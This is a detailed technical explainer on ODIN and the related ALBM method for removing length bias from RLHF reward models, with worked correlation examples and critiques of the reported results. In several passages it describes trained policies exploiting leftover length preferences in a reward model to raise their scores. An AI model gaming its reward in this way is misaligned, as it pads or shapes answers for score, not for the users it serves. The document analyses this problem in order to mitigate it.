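ODIN computes the correlation over the "global minibatch", meaning all the answers on all the GPUs. Each GPU scores its own answers and then receives the scores and lengths from the others. The GPUs need this exchange only in the forward pass. One answer's score does not depend on any other answer, so each GPU can compute the gradient for its own scores while treating the rest as fixed numbers.

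### Orthogonal heads and weight normalization

Chen and colleagues expected the correlations to stay short of perfect in practice, because training uses small batches and the policy will later produce unfamiliar answers. They added a third loss to keep the heads apart:

orthogonality loss = |W_Q W_Lᵀ|.

This is the absolute value of the dot product of the two weight vectors, which is zero when they are perpendicular. In that case, moving the features h along W_L changes r_L but not r_Q.

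The two scores can be correlated even when the weights are perpendicular. Suppose there are two features, with W_Q = (1, 0) and W_L = (0, 1), so that r_Q is the first feature and r_L is the second. If both features increase with length, so do both scores. In general, the covariance of the scores is W_Q Σ W_Lᵀ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. This is zero for all perpendicular weights only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

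The orthogonality loss therefore depends on the other two. Chen and colleagues train every parameter of the network, so its features can change. They argue that the ranking and length losses lead the network to represent quality and length, and the orthogonality loss makes it represent them in perpendicular directions.

The orthogonality loss probably does little at the start of training, because two random vectors with 4,096 entries are already almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.01. But the ranking loss gives both heads the same gradient, which would tend to align them over time, and the orthogonality loss counteracts this. In the experiments, adding it further reduced most of the length correlations by a small amount and produced somewhat better policies.

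The length and orthogonality losses share a trivial solution, W_Q = 0. The dot product of W_Q and W_L is then zero, and the quality head gives every answer a score of zero, so its scores have no covariance with length. The length head could still do all the ranking, but nothing useful would remain once it was removed.

To prevent this, Chen and colleagues apply weight normalization to both heads before computing any scores or losses. Salimans and Kingma (2016), in *Weight Normalization*, introduced this technique to speed up training. It writes a weight vector w as

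w = g · v / ‖v‖,

where the vector v sets the direction and the number g sets the size. The norm of w is then g, whatever the value of v.

This rules out W_Q = 0 only if g stays away from zero. In Salimans and Kingma's method, g is a trained parameter, so it could shrink to zero, and Chen and colleagues do not say whether they fix it. The orthogonality loss would push g down, because it is proportional to the size of each vector, so it falls when either shrinks. The length loss would not have this effect, because multiplying all scores by a positive constant leaves their correlation with length unchanged.

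Even a fixed g does not ensure that the quality head is useful, because the features could vary very little in the direction of W_Q or vary in ways unrelated to quality. Only the ranking loss connects the scores to people's preferences, and it applies to the sum of the two heads' outputs, not to r_Q alone.

*CoLD* (2025) applies a similar pair of correlation losses to a model that scores individual steps in mathematical solutions. It warns that correlation constraints alone may produce a degenerate model that ignores correctness, and it adds a loss on the combined reward, which serves the same purpose as ODIN's ranking loss. ODIN's quality head did not collapse in practice, since its accuracy on held-out pairs stayed close to that of an ordinary reward model.

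### The full objective

The complete loss is

ranking loss + λ_L · length loss(y⁺) + λ_L · length loss(y⁻) + λ_O · orthogonality loss.

The length loss appears twice, once for the preferred responses in the batch and once for the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues set both λ_L and λ_O to 1 and report that this worked reasonably well without much tuning.

With these weights, the length losses can matter more than the ranking loss. A model that favours neither response has a ranking loss of log 2, or 0.69, so that loss can fall by at most 0.69. If both heads start out uncorrelated with length, the two length losses can fall by a total of 2. A head that tracks length is also easy to learn, so much of the early improvement may come from that head.

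The training data came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. Chen and colleagues kept the English examples and turned each prompt with k ranked responses into k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which gave 22,065 pairs in total. They trained for three passes over the data, or about 520 updates. They tried three learning rates and kept the model with the highest validation accuracy, so the length correlation did not affect the choice.

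They then trained the policy on r_Q with the usual KL penalty. Keeping r_L would undo the separation, because the sum r_Q + r_L is an ordinary reward model fitted to the same preferences. Even a small length reward could affect the policy, since their KL weight for PPO was at most 0.02. Scoring an answer with r_Q alone also takes no more compute than using an ordinary reward model.

### Zero correlation is weaker than independence

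Two quantities are independent if knowing one says nothing about the probabilities of the other. Independent quantities always have a Pearson correlation of zero, provided that both vary, but the reverse is not true. A batch of four answers is enough to show the difference:

| Length | r_Q | r_L | Length minus its mean, times r_Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | −150 |
| 200 | −1 | 0.2 | 50 |
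| 300 | −1 | 0.3 | −50 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.4 | 150 |

The mean length is 250 and the mean of r_Q is zero. The last column sums to zero, so the covariance and the Pearson correlation between r_Q and length are also zero. The length head's output increases linearly with length, so their correlation is 1. The length loss for this batch is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, the lowest possible value.

Yet length completely determines the quality score. The four values fit the curve

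r_Q = ( (len − 250)² − 12,500 ) / 10,000.

r_Q is 1 for half of the answers in the batch, but it is 1 for every answer with 100 tokens. The Spearman and Kendall correlations are also zero here, so they would not reveal this dependence on length.

A policy trained on this r_Q would still learn to change its length. If it normally writes 300 tokens, it can gain two points by writing 400. At β = 0.5, that gain multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e⁴, or about 55. A policy that normally writes 200 tokens can gain the same two points by writing 100. On average, the quality head doesn't favor long or short answers, but it scores extreme lengths much higher than middling ones.

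This example is artificial, and the ranking loss would discourage such a curve if it predicted people's choices badly. But a milder curve could remain after training if it fitted the preference data. Li and colleagues criticize Pearson-based methods, including ODIN, for capturing only linear correlation. They instead penalize mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero only when the two are independent. In the batch above, length and r_Q share one bit of mutual information, the maximum for a score with two equally common values.

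### The correlations compare different prompts

Preferred responses tend to be longer than rejected ones, and a good quality head should give them higher scores. A single correlation across both groups would penalize the quality head for this legitimate gap in scores. Applying the length loss to each group separately has the advantage, which Chen and colleagues don't discuss, of leaving the gap out of the calculation.

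The disadvantage is that each correlation then includes only one response from each pair, so it compares responses to different prompts. The length loss therefore doesn't directly constrain the difference that matters for the policy, which is between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Rare exceptions occur when a prompt has several ranked responses, and so produces several pairs, and two of those pairs end up in the same batch.

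Prompts A and B from the opening example show what this permits. Take two prompts of each kind, and suppose that people preferred the longer answer on one and the shorter answer on the other:

| Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| A, longer preferred | 200 tokens, r_Q = 2 | 100 tokens, r_Q = 1 |
| A, shorter preferred | 100 tokens, r_Q = 1 | 200 tokens, r_Q = 2 |
| B, longer preferred | 400 tokens, r_Q = 1.5 | 300 tokens, r_Q = 0.5 |
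| B, shorter preferred | 300 tokens, r_Q = 0.5 | 400 tokens, r_Q = 1.5 |

Each column contains the same four combinations of length and score as the original example, so both correlations are zero. The quality head still scores the longer answer one point higher on every prompt, regardless of which answer people preferred.

The ranking loss does not necessarily correct this, because it constrains only the sum of the heads. Suppose the reward that best fits the preference data rises by 0.4 points per 100 tokens between answers to the same prompt. The length head could supply all of this, or it could supply 0.1 and leave 0.3 to the quality head. The length head's output would correlate perfectly with length in both cases.

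To keep its own correlation at zero, the quality head would have to lower its scores on prompts that usually get long answers. It can do this without increasing the ranking loss, because adding a constant c(x) to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change that loss. The network also receives the prompt, so it can roughly predict how long the answers will be. The loss does not rule out this solution, but whether training leads to it is an empirical question.

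One remedy is to remove the differences between prompts before measuring the relation with length. Lamparth and colleagues do this in one version of their statistic for how much a reward relies on a feature. They subtract each prompt's average score and average feature value, so adding c(x) to the scores does not change the result. In the table above, the subtraction leaves scores of +0.5 for every longer answer and −0.5 for every shorter one, and the correlation with length rises from 0 to 1. They also suggest calculating the statistic both ways. If a feature has a large effect before the subtraction and a small one after it, the reliance comes mostly from differences between prompts, which the policy cannot change.

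### The case against a fixed length penalty

A simpler way to discourage long answers is to train an ordinary reward model and subtract a penalty for each token during policy training, giving a reward of r(x, y) − α · len(y). To remove the correlation with length, α has to satisfy

cov(r − α · len, len) = cov(r, len) − α · var(len) = 0,

so the right value is

α = cov(r, len) / var(len) = corr(r, len) · sd(r) / sd(len),

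where sd is the standard deviation.

Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty that uses only part of this formula. They added (1 − len(y)/N) · σ to the reward, where N is a maximum desired length and σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of the rewards in a batch. This sets α = σ/N, which follows sd(r) but ignores both the correlation and the spread of lengths. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not increase during training. On RLCD, the penalty shortened the average answer from 94 to 72 tokens, but the resulting policy won only 44% of simulated comparisons against ordinary PPO.

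Chen and colleagues object that the covariance between reward and length keeps changing as training alters the policy's answers. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 1, lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, and their correlation is 0.6. A penalty of 0.006 points per token then removes the correlation. If the correlation between the original scores and length later falls to 0.3 while both standard deviations stay the same, the penalty should be 0.003. Keeping the old penalty would give the penalized scores a correlation of −0.3 with length, so shorter answers would tend to score higher.

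The ODIN paper compared its method with a length penalty that subtracts a constant α from the reward for each token, and searched for good values of α between one millionth and one thousandth of a point. The penalty adds a setting to policy training, where a trial takes hours. ODIN deals with length while training the reward model, so policy training needs no extra setting. In the paper's experiments, the penalty gave better results than an ordinary reward model but worse results than ODIN.

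The objection about changing covariance also applies to ODIN. Its quality head is fixed before policy training begins, and its correlation with length is low on OpenAssistant answers but may not be low on the answers the policy later writes. In the batch with the U-shaped scores, the correlation is zero across all four lengths. If the policy writes only answers of 300 and 400 tokens, the correlation becomes 1, although the reward model has not changed.

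Lamparth and colleagues make this point about corrections to reward models in general and include ODIN among their examples. Developers estimate a feature's effect from one set of answers, but the policy responds to the reward on another. A penalty that re-estimated α from each new batch would adjust to changes in the answers, at least for the linear part of the relation. Chen and colleagues compared ODIN only with a constant penalty, so it is unclear whether an adaptive one would have worked as well.

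## What ODIN measured in the reward model and in the trained policy

Chen and colleagues first measured how closely the scores from ODIN's quality head correlated with response length on held-out preference pairs. They then trained policies using that head's scores as the reward and compared them with policies trained on an ordinary reward model. Every reward model and policy they trained started from Vicuna-7B.

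### Correlation and accuracy on held-out pairs

The ordinary reward model was trained on the same OpenAssistant pairs as ODIN, and the test pairs also come from OpenAssistant. The table gives the paper's reported correlations between score and length, using only the quality head for ODIN.

| Reward model | Pearson | Kendall | Spearman | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | 0.422 | 0.338 | 70.1% |
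| ODIN, length loss only | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 70.1% |
| ODIN, length and orthogonality losses | −0.03 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 69.2% |

The length loss alone removes almost all of the Pearson correlation with length without lowering accuracy, which leaves little for the orthogonality loss to improve. Adding the orthogonality loss lowers accuracy by 0.9 points.

In the first row, the Kendall correlation is larger than the Spearman correlation, although it is usually smaller on the same data. If scores and lengths followed a joint normal distribution with a Pearson correlation of 0.451, the Spearman correlation would be about 0.43 and the Kendall correlation about 0.30. The two columns may therefore be swapped. A swap would not change the conclusion, since both correlations are close to zero for both versions of ODIN.

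Chen and colleagues emphasize the rank correlations because training penalized only the Pearson correlation. They suggest that this helps explain why ODIN did better than a length penalty, which can remove only a linear relation. The low rank correlations make a steadily rising or falling curve unlikely but don't rule out a U-shaped one. The paper doesn't mention averaging by prompt, so all these correlations appear to be pooled.

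### How often the quality head picks the longer answer

*ODIN* also reports accuracy separately for pairs in which people preferred the longer response (longer-chosen, 66% of the test set) and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one (longer-rejected). These figures show how often each reward model scores the longer response higher, because it does so whenever it is right on a longer-chosen pair or wrong on a longer-rejected pair.

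For ODIN with both losses, the calculation is

0.66 × 82.4% + 0.34 × (100% − 45.4%) = 54.4% + 18.6% ≈ 73%.

For the ordinary reward model it is

0.66 × 86.8% + 0.34 × (100% − 39.3%) = 57.3% + 20.6% ≈ 78%.

The last column below is calculated in this way from the paper's tables and does not appear in the paper.

| Source of the choice | Accuracy, longer-chosen | Accuracy, longer-rejected | Picks the longer answer |
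|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| ODIN, length loss only | 83.3% | 44.8% | 74% |
| ODIN, both losses | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |
| Human labels | 100% | 100% | 66% |

The same weights give overall accuracies within about 0.6 points of the reported ones, so rounding in the 66% should not matter much.

The pooled Pearson correlation fell by more than 90%, but the share of pairs in which the longer answer scored higher fell by only five points. That share remained above the 66% in the human labels. Even when people preferred the shorter answer, the quality head scored the longer one higher in more than half of those pairs.

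The 73% rate shows that the quality head's choices are clearly related to length. A reward model that was right on 70% of the pairs where people preferred the longer answer, and on 70% of those where they preferred the shorter one, would pick the longer answer only 56% of the time. But the rate doesn't prove that the quality head overvalues length. The longer answers may be better in many of these pairs. People also disagree with one another, while a reward model always ranks the same two answers the same way. If people chose the longer answer 66% of the time on every pair, the most accurate reward model would choose it every time.

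Two explanations could reconcile this with a pooled correlation near zero. The first is that the quality head scores longer answers higher within each prompt, but gives lower scores overall to answers on prompts that draw long ones, so the two effects cancel, as they did for prompts A and B in the opening example. A policy trained on such a head would still learn to write longer answers.

In the second, the longer answer wins often but by small margins. For example, it might score 0.2 points higher on three prompts and 0.6 points lower on a fourth, with the same difference in length each time. It would then win 75% of pairs, but the covariance within prompts would be zero. A policy would learn to write slightly more on most prompts and much less on a few, which could be sensible if those few need short answers.

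The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these cases. A within-prompt correlation would help, but the paper does not report one. Lamparth and colleagues later measured it for two other corrections, but not for ODIN.

The split by pair type also weakens Chen and colleagues' argument that the quality head made better use of content, since it lost little accuracy even though it could no longer exploit length. If the head still favours the longer answer in 73% of pairs, it may have kept much of the useful information in length. Always choosing the longer answer would be right 66% of the time on this test set, only about four points less than the ordinary reward model.

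ODIN gained 6.1 points of accuracy on pairs where the longer answer was rejected and lost 4.4 points on the more common pairs where the longer answer was chosen, for a net loss of about 0.8 points. Subtracting a little from the score of every longer answer would also raise accuracy on the first group and lower it on the second, so the more even accuracy doesn't require the model to be better at judging content. Evidence on whether the quality head is a better guide to quality has to come from the policies trained on it.

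### Scoring policies at equal length

Chen and colleagues trained the policies on 7,494 OpenAssistant prompts with two algorithms, PPO and ReMax. ReMax is simpler than PPO and needs less memory. It compares the reward of a sampled answer with the reward of the policy's greedy answer, produced by always taking the most probable next token. If the sampled answer scores higher, training makes it more likely.

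GPT-4 judged answers to the 300 open-ended prompts in the test set of LIMA, a small instruction dataset. For each prompt, it rated one answer from the trained policy and one from the original Vicuna-7B on a scale from 1 to 10. It then rated them again in the opposite order, because its ratings depend partly on which answer comes first. An answer won if it got the higher rating both times, or once with a tie the other time.

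The paper combines the results into a win score:

win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / number of prompts.

A win score of 50 means that the policy won and lost equally often against Vicuna-7B. Unlike a win rate, the score runs from −50 to 150, and it changes by two points for each percentage point of win rate. A policy that wins on 50% of prompts, ties on 30% and loses on 20% has a win score of 80 and a win rate of 65%, with ties counted as half.

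GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, and the instructions may have encouraged this by listing "level of details" among the things to rate. To account for length, Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings, plotted each one's win score against its average answer length, and drew the Pareto front for each method. A policy is on the front if no other policy from that method scores higher with answers that are as short or shorter. One method is better than another at a given length if its front is higher there.

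A Pareto front is a fairer test than a single win rate, because a method gains nothing from just making answers longer. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), which tests reward models with a causal regularization term, later used one to compare its PPO runs with runs that used an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty.

A front shows what a method can achieve with its best settings, not what a typical run achieves. It also favours lucky runs. For the policy with a win score of 80, the standard error over 300 prompts is about 4.5 points. If 20 equally good runs ended at the same length with independent errors this large, the best would appear about 8 points better than it really was. With five runs, it would appear about 5 points better. The actual errors are probably not independent, since all runs answered the same prompts and were compared with the same Vicuna answers, but a larger search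 still tends to raise the front.

### What tuning achieved without ODIN

Before turning to ODIN, Chen and colleagues tried to control length by tuning reinforcement learning while keeping the ordinary reward model. For PPO, they varied five settings, including the learning rate and the KL weight. The values they list allow 324 combinations, but they did not finish the runs with the smallest KL weight. Each run took about 11 hours on eight GPUs.

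A larger KL weight kept responses from getting too long, but it also kept the policy close to Vicuna-7B and lowered the win score. Without reward clipping, tighter limits on each policy update raised the front by around 2.5 points, less than the standard error of one run. Clipping keeps rewards between −c and c to reduce the policy's incentive to produce extreme scores. With clipping, the tightest and loosest update limits both did better than the one in between.

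Reward clipping helped at some values of c. With ReMax, the strictest limit, c = 1, could hinder learning because the policy no longer gained from answers with higher rewards.

PPO can collect a large batch of answers and make several updates from it, so later updates use answers from a slightly older policy. Larger batches made long answers more likely and, near Vicuna's own length, gave lower win scores than updating on fresh answers every time. Chen and colleagues had expected larger batches to reduce exploitation of the reward model.

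They found no simple rule for choosing these settings together, which is their main practical argument for correcting the reward model instead.

### Policies trained on the quality head

For both PPO and ReMax, ODIN's front was higher than the baseline's at every length from 210 tokens upward. The paper presents this result only in a graph, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly.

The baseline fronts combined runs with reward clipping and runs with length penalties, and they drew on a wider search and more computing time than the ODIN fronts. A larger search tends to raise a front, so this should have favoured the baselines, which makes ODIN's lead more convincing.

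The cut-off at 210 tokens is less helpful. Vicuna-7B's answers average 220 tokens, and Chen and colleagues regard an average below 210 as a possible sign of poor quality. That is a reasonable guess about Vicuna, but the cut-off excludes the lengths at which a method for reducing wordiness might be most useful. The result supports the claim that ODIN produces better answers at or above the original length, but it gives little evidence about whether ODIN can produce good answers that are much shorter.

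Some policies on ODIN's front also wrote longer answers than Vicuna-7B, the model they started from. The paper examines policies that averaged 230, 245 and 260 tokens, the last of which is 18% above Vicuna-7B's average. Discarding the length head therefore did not keep answers at their original length in every run. The additional text may have been useful, or the policy may have exploited a preference for longer answers that remained in the quality head. The paper has no table comparing average lengths for ODIN and the ordinary reward model at identical training settings, which would show how much growth ODIN prevented.

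A separate test compared ODIN more directly with length penalties. Chen and colleagues tried six penalty sizes with ReMax and four with PPO, and kept the other settings the same across methods. The length penalty therefore had several runs for each combination of those settings, which gave it more chances of a high score. It still ranked second with both algorithms, behind ODIN and ahead of the ordinary reward model.

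The paper illustrates the difference with two prompts. The first is a question about what a LaTeX command for table cells does. The ODIN policy explains in 96 tokens that it makes a cell span several lines. A ReMax policy trained on the ordinary reward model takes 285 tokens, wrongly describes the command as centring a row of five items, and adds a long example table. The second is a request for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9. The ODIN policy and a length-penalized PPO policy both reply that the answer is 8, but ODIN's reply has 18 tokens and the PPO policy's has 69, mostly pleasantries. Two selected examples illustrate this padding but can't establish a pattern.

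### Direct comparisons by GPT-4 and by people

Most of the win scores come from comparing policies with Vicuna-7B, not with each other. A policy that scores higher against a common opponent is usually better, but a judge won't necessarily prefer its answers to those of a lower-scoring policy. Chen and colleagues therefore chose policies with similar average lengths from the fronts and compared them side by side. They made three comparisons for ReMax, at 230, 245 and 260 tokens, and two for PPO, at 230 and 240.

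Both GPT-4 and eight college students rated the answers. For each group of comparisons, the study used 60 of the LIMA prompts and showed the students the two answers in random order. Each student rated 90 samples, and each sample received at least three ratings. Eight students rating 90 samples each would give 720 ratings, but five comparisons of 60 prompts, with three ratings per prompt, would need at least 900. The paper does not explain the difference.

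The students preferred ODIN's policy in all five comparisons, by the largest margin at 260 tokens. With only 60 prompts, the standard error of a win score is about 10 points, so a modest lead in any one comparison could be due to chance. Five leads in the same direction are stronger evidence, but the comparisons are not independent because the ODIN policies all learned from the same kind of reward model.

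The human ratings also help with a weakness of the fronts. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4's scores to choose which policies to compare, so those scores may overstate the quality of the chosen policies. The students' ratings played no part in that choice. The students' instructions also listed brevity as one of four criteria, whereas GPT-4's mentioned detail. ODIN's lead is therefore unlikely to come from one set of instructions favouring short or long answers, though policies with the same average length can still differ in length on individual prompts.

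A larger gap in the evidence is that Chen and colleagues did not compare ODIN's answers directly with those of a policy trained on the ordinary reward model without a length penalty. In all five comparisons, the other policy was trained with a penalty. This was the stronger of the two baselines in the earlier test, so beating it is an achievement. Lamparth and colleagues point out the missing comparison, and add that the study used only one starting policy and did not measure whether other undesirable traits increased as length came under control.

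### Benchmarks and later attempts

Chen and colleagues also tested whether training had damaged Vicuna-7B's existing abilities. They used BBH (hard reasoning tasks), DROP (reading comprehension with arithmetic), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table compares policies of equal average length.

| Reward model used in training | Average length (tokens) | BBH | DROP | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
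|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Vicuna-7B) | 220 | 36.92 | 29.02 | 49.81 | 32.68 |
| ODIN | 230 | 37.07 | 29.05 | 49.86 | 34.64 |
| Ordinary | 230 | 36.94 | 28.70 | 49.85 | 33.90 |
| ODIN | 245 | 37.09 | 29.10 | 49.83 | 34.67 |
| Ordinary | 245 | 36.70 | 28.91 | 49.74 | 33.89 |
| ODIN | 260 | 37.10 | 28.94 | 49.87 | 34.63 |
| Ordinary | 260 | 37.55 | 28.27 | 49.96 | 33.66 |

ODIN scores higher than the ordinary reward model in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but every difference is less than one point. The two exceptions are BBH and MMLU at 260 tokens, so the paper's remark that ODIN could do better at every length does not hold for every benchmark. The largest and most consistent advantage is on TruthfulQA, at 0.74 to 0.97 points, or six to eight of the test's 817 questions. The table is good evidence that ODIN did not harm these abilities, which is all Chen and colleagues expected, but weak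 evidence that it improved them.

Other groups have since trained ODIN, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* did so on the newer Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B models. Lamparth and colleagues describe two attempts with less favourable results than the original. On WebGPT, a judge preferred the ODIN policy's answers in 28% of cases and the ordinary policy's in 31%. But the comparison used both policies at the same training step instead of matching their answer lengths, and ODIN's answers were shorter, at 206 tokens against 261. If the judge favours long answers, this difference could have hidden an improvement.

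The other attempt used OpenLLaMA-3B and reported length-controlled win rates, which estimate how often one model would beat another if their answers were equally long. ODIN's policy scored 12.19%, compared with 18.97% for the policy trained on an ordinary reward model. The model had scored 16.97% before any reinforcement learning, so ODIN training lowered its score. Lamparth and colleagues note that the re-implementation may have failed.

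## Keeping the length component and weighting it by the prompt

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) reports the WebGPT test in which ODIN's policy failed to beat the ordinary one. Bu, Huo and colleagues argue that ODIN discards too much by dropping the length component. Some prompts call for a long answer and others for a short one, so a reward model that always ignores length will sometimes disagree with people when they are right. Their alternative, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), splits the reward much as ODIN does, then adds the length component back, multiplied by a weight that depends on the prompt.

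Bu and colleagues expect users to want detail when they ask for something to be explained as if to a five-year-old, and a direct answer when they ask what makes garlic spicy. On WebGPT, their ordinary reward model scored longer answers higher whether people had preferred the longer or the shorter response. ODIN's scores hardly changed with length in either case. Bu and colleagues consider both patterns wrong.

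### How ALBM learns the weight

ALBM's reward is

r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + w(x) · r_L(x, y).

Three heads share one language model. Two produce r_Q and r_L from the prompt and response, as in ODIN. The third produces the weight w(x) from features of the prompt alone. A weight of 0 gives r_Q, the reward ODIN uses to train a policy, and a weight of 1 gives r_Q + r_L, the sum ODIN fits to preferences. Bu and colleagues state no limits on w, so it could also be negative, which would penalise length. The extra heads lengthen a forward pass by 0.75%.

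The training loss has four parts. The length loss and the orthogonality loss are the same as ODIN's. The main ranking loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on the weighted sum. If m and b are again the margins by which r_Q and r_L favour the preferred response, it equals

−log σ( m + w(x) · b ).

The fourth part applies a Bradley-Terry loss to each head separately:

−log σ(m) − log σ(b).

With this addition, −log σ(m) penalizes a quality head that predicts nothing. This discourages the length head from doing all the ranking, which ODIN's losses allow in principle. The separate losses also fix the scale of r_L. The main ranking loss can't do this because doubling w and halving r_L leaves their product unchanged.

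But minimising −log σ(m) also trains the quality head to learn length, since length helps to predict which response people preferred. Only the length loss counteracts this and, as in ODIN, it doesn't stop the quality head from favouring longer answers to the same prompt.

The weight has no label and no loss of its own. It learns only from the main ranking loss, whose slope is

−∂loss / ∂w = b · σ( −m − w(x) · b ).

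Since σ is always positive, the sign depends on b. A pair raises the weight for its prompt if the preferred response has the higher r_L, usually because it is longer, and lowers the weight otherwise. The prompt head generalises from these pairs to new prompts. In effect, it learns how often the longer response is preferred for each kind of prompt, after allowing for what r_Q already explains.

### A definition and a tutorial

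Suppose one user asks for a one-line definition of recursion and another asks for a tutorial on it. Each prompt has a 40-token answer and a 640-token answer. Assume the two components give the same scores on both prompts, so that only the weight differs. The quality score r_Q is 1.2 for the short answer and 0.9 for the long one. The length score r_L is the token count divided by 400, which gives 0.1 for the short answer and 1.6 for the long one.

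| Weight | Short answer | Long answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (length discarded) | 1.20 | 0.90 | Short |
| 0.1 (definition) | 1.21 | 1.06 | Short |
| 0.6 (tutorial) | 1.26 | 1.86 | Long |
| 1 (full sum) | 1.30 | 2.50 | Long |

The ranking changes at a weight of 0.2, where the long answer's length advantage (1.5 × 0.2) equals its quality deficit (0.3). Any constant weight picks the same answer for both users, whereas ALBM can give the first user the short answer and the second the long one.

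The weight can make longer responses score higher on this prompt, but it can't set a target of about 600 tokens, because the length loss pushes r_L towards a linear function of length. At a weight of 0.6, every 100 extra tokens add 0.15 points, however long the tutorial already is, so a 2,000-token version with the same r_Q would score 3.9. Only a fall in r_Q or the KL penalty discourages padding.

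The example is artificial because the quality head also receives the prompt. A good quality head would score a one-line answer to a tutorial request poorly because it teaches nothing. The reward model can therefore still account for what longer answers contain after r_L is discarded. The case for adding length back is strongest if the length loss has stopped r_Q from learning the value of that content.

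### Accuracy against people's choices

Bu and colleagues worked mainly with WebGPT, which has 19,600 comparisons, and with Vicuna-7B. They compared ALBM with an ordinary reward model, with ODIN, and with a reward model trained on length-balanced data, as Singhal and colleagues did.

They also split the test pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" data, but these names are misleading. A pair counts as length-neutral if people preferred the shorter response, and as length-sensitive otherwise. The label therefore depends on which response won, not on what the prompt called for, and pairs from the same prompt could get different labels. The table uses the terms longer-chosen and longer-rejected instead, and converts the paper's failure rates into accuracies. The last column is not in the paper. It assumes that 59% of pairs are longer-chosen, a share that reproduces all four overall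 accuracies to within about half a point.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Spearman correlation with length | Accuracy, longer-chosen | Accuracy, longer-rejected | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.511 | 80.6% | 35.8% | 74% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.107 | 55.7% | 62.8% | 48% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.067 | 54.9% | 61.0% | 48% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.021 | 69.5% | 53.5% | 60% |

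ODIN lost 4.3 points of accuracy here, compared with less than one point in its original test on OpenAssistant. Its error rate on pairs where the longer answer was preferred more than doubled, from 19% to 45%. Always picking the longer answer would be right on about 59% of all the test pairs, slightly more often than ODIN was. These figures are the best support for the claim that removing length lowers agreement with people.

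ALBM beats ODIN by 5.3 points, which is too large a gap to dismiss as noise, but it beats the ordinary reward model by only one point. The paper doesn't give the size of the test set, but with 2,000 pairs the standard error of a single accuracy would also be about one point.

ALBM picks the longer answer 60% of the time, about as often as people do, but its correlation with length is the closest to zero. ODIN picks the longer answer less than half the time, and its correlation is slightly further from zero. ALBM's near-zero correlation is surprising because its reward deliberately includes length. Its scores may rise with length among answers to the same prompt but fall with length across prompts, as in the opening example. Or Bu and colleagues may have measured only the quality component, although the table describes the figures as correlations of the reward scores.

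ALBM also did worse than the ordinary reward model in three of the five settings the paper reports. The first three rows below use Vicuna-7B, and the last two change the base model.

| Setting | Ordinary | Balanced data | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| RM-static | 63.4% | 63.3% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Stack | 60.7% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.5% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
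| Vicuna-13B | 63.3% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 62.9% |

Averaged over the five settings, ALBM's accuracy is about 0.1 points below the ordinary reward model's. It is more accurate than ODIN and balanced data in all five. Its correlation with length is between 0.20 and 0.32 in the last four rows, so the near-zero figure on WebGPT is not typical. The ordinary reward model's correlation is higher in each case. ALBM avoids most of the accuracy loss of the other two corrections, but it doesn't reliably improve accuracy over the ordinary reward model.

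These comparisons do not show whether the weight needs to depend on the prompt. Where people usually prefer the longer answer, adding back a fixed share of r_L would also raise accuracy, but Bu and colleagues did not test a constant weight. ALBM also differs from ODIN in its separate ranking losses, which could account for some of the gain.

The paper's evidence on adaptation comes from four Reddit forums in the SHP dataset, covering academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. Bu and colleagues lengthened the preferred responses and shortened the rejected ones, measured accuracy, then did the reverse and measured it again. They call the absolute difference between the two accuracies the "length effect". Across the forums, ALBM's length effect tracked the correlation between human ratings and length more closely than the other models' did.

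Four forums is a small sample, and taking the absolute value hides whether a model favours long or short answers. Reddit ratings are also a poor reference for how much length ought to matter, since a longer legal answer may earn votes for its content. The paper doesn't report the weights, so we can't check whether a request for a definition gets a lower weight than a request for a tutorial.

### The policies trained with ALBM

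Bu and colleagues trained a policy with PPO on each reward model, starting from the same Vicuna-7B, and took checkpoints at the same training step. They used GPT-4o to compare each policy's answers with those of a baseline, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. The baseline's answers averaged 261 tokens. The win rates below count a tie as half a win. The last two columns split the prompts by whether people had preferred the longer response in the original data.

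| Policy | Average length (tokens) | Win rate | Longer-chosen | Longer-rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 198 | 33% | 30% | 36% |
| Balanced data | 125 | 40% | 32% | 48% |
| ODIN | 206 | 48.5% | 43% | 54% |
| ALBM | 228 | 54.5% | 55% | 54% |

ALBM prevented about half of the growth in length, and ODIN prevented almost all of it. The balanced data made answers much shorter than before training, and much worse in GPT-4o's judgement.

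ALBM's policy beat the ordinary one with answers that were 13% shorter, so a judge's preference for length would have counted against it. This is better evidence that ALBM removed some harmful length bias than the accuracy figures are. But every percentage in the two subsets is an even number, which suggests that each had only 50 prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error of ALBM's win rate would be about 4 points, and the win rate is only 4.5 points above 50%. Lamparth and colleagues also note that the result comes from a single run without reported uncertainty. In a separate PPO test by Li and colleagues, ALBM's policy wrote slightly shorter answers than the baseline, at 722 tokens against 754.

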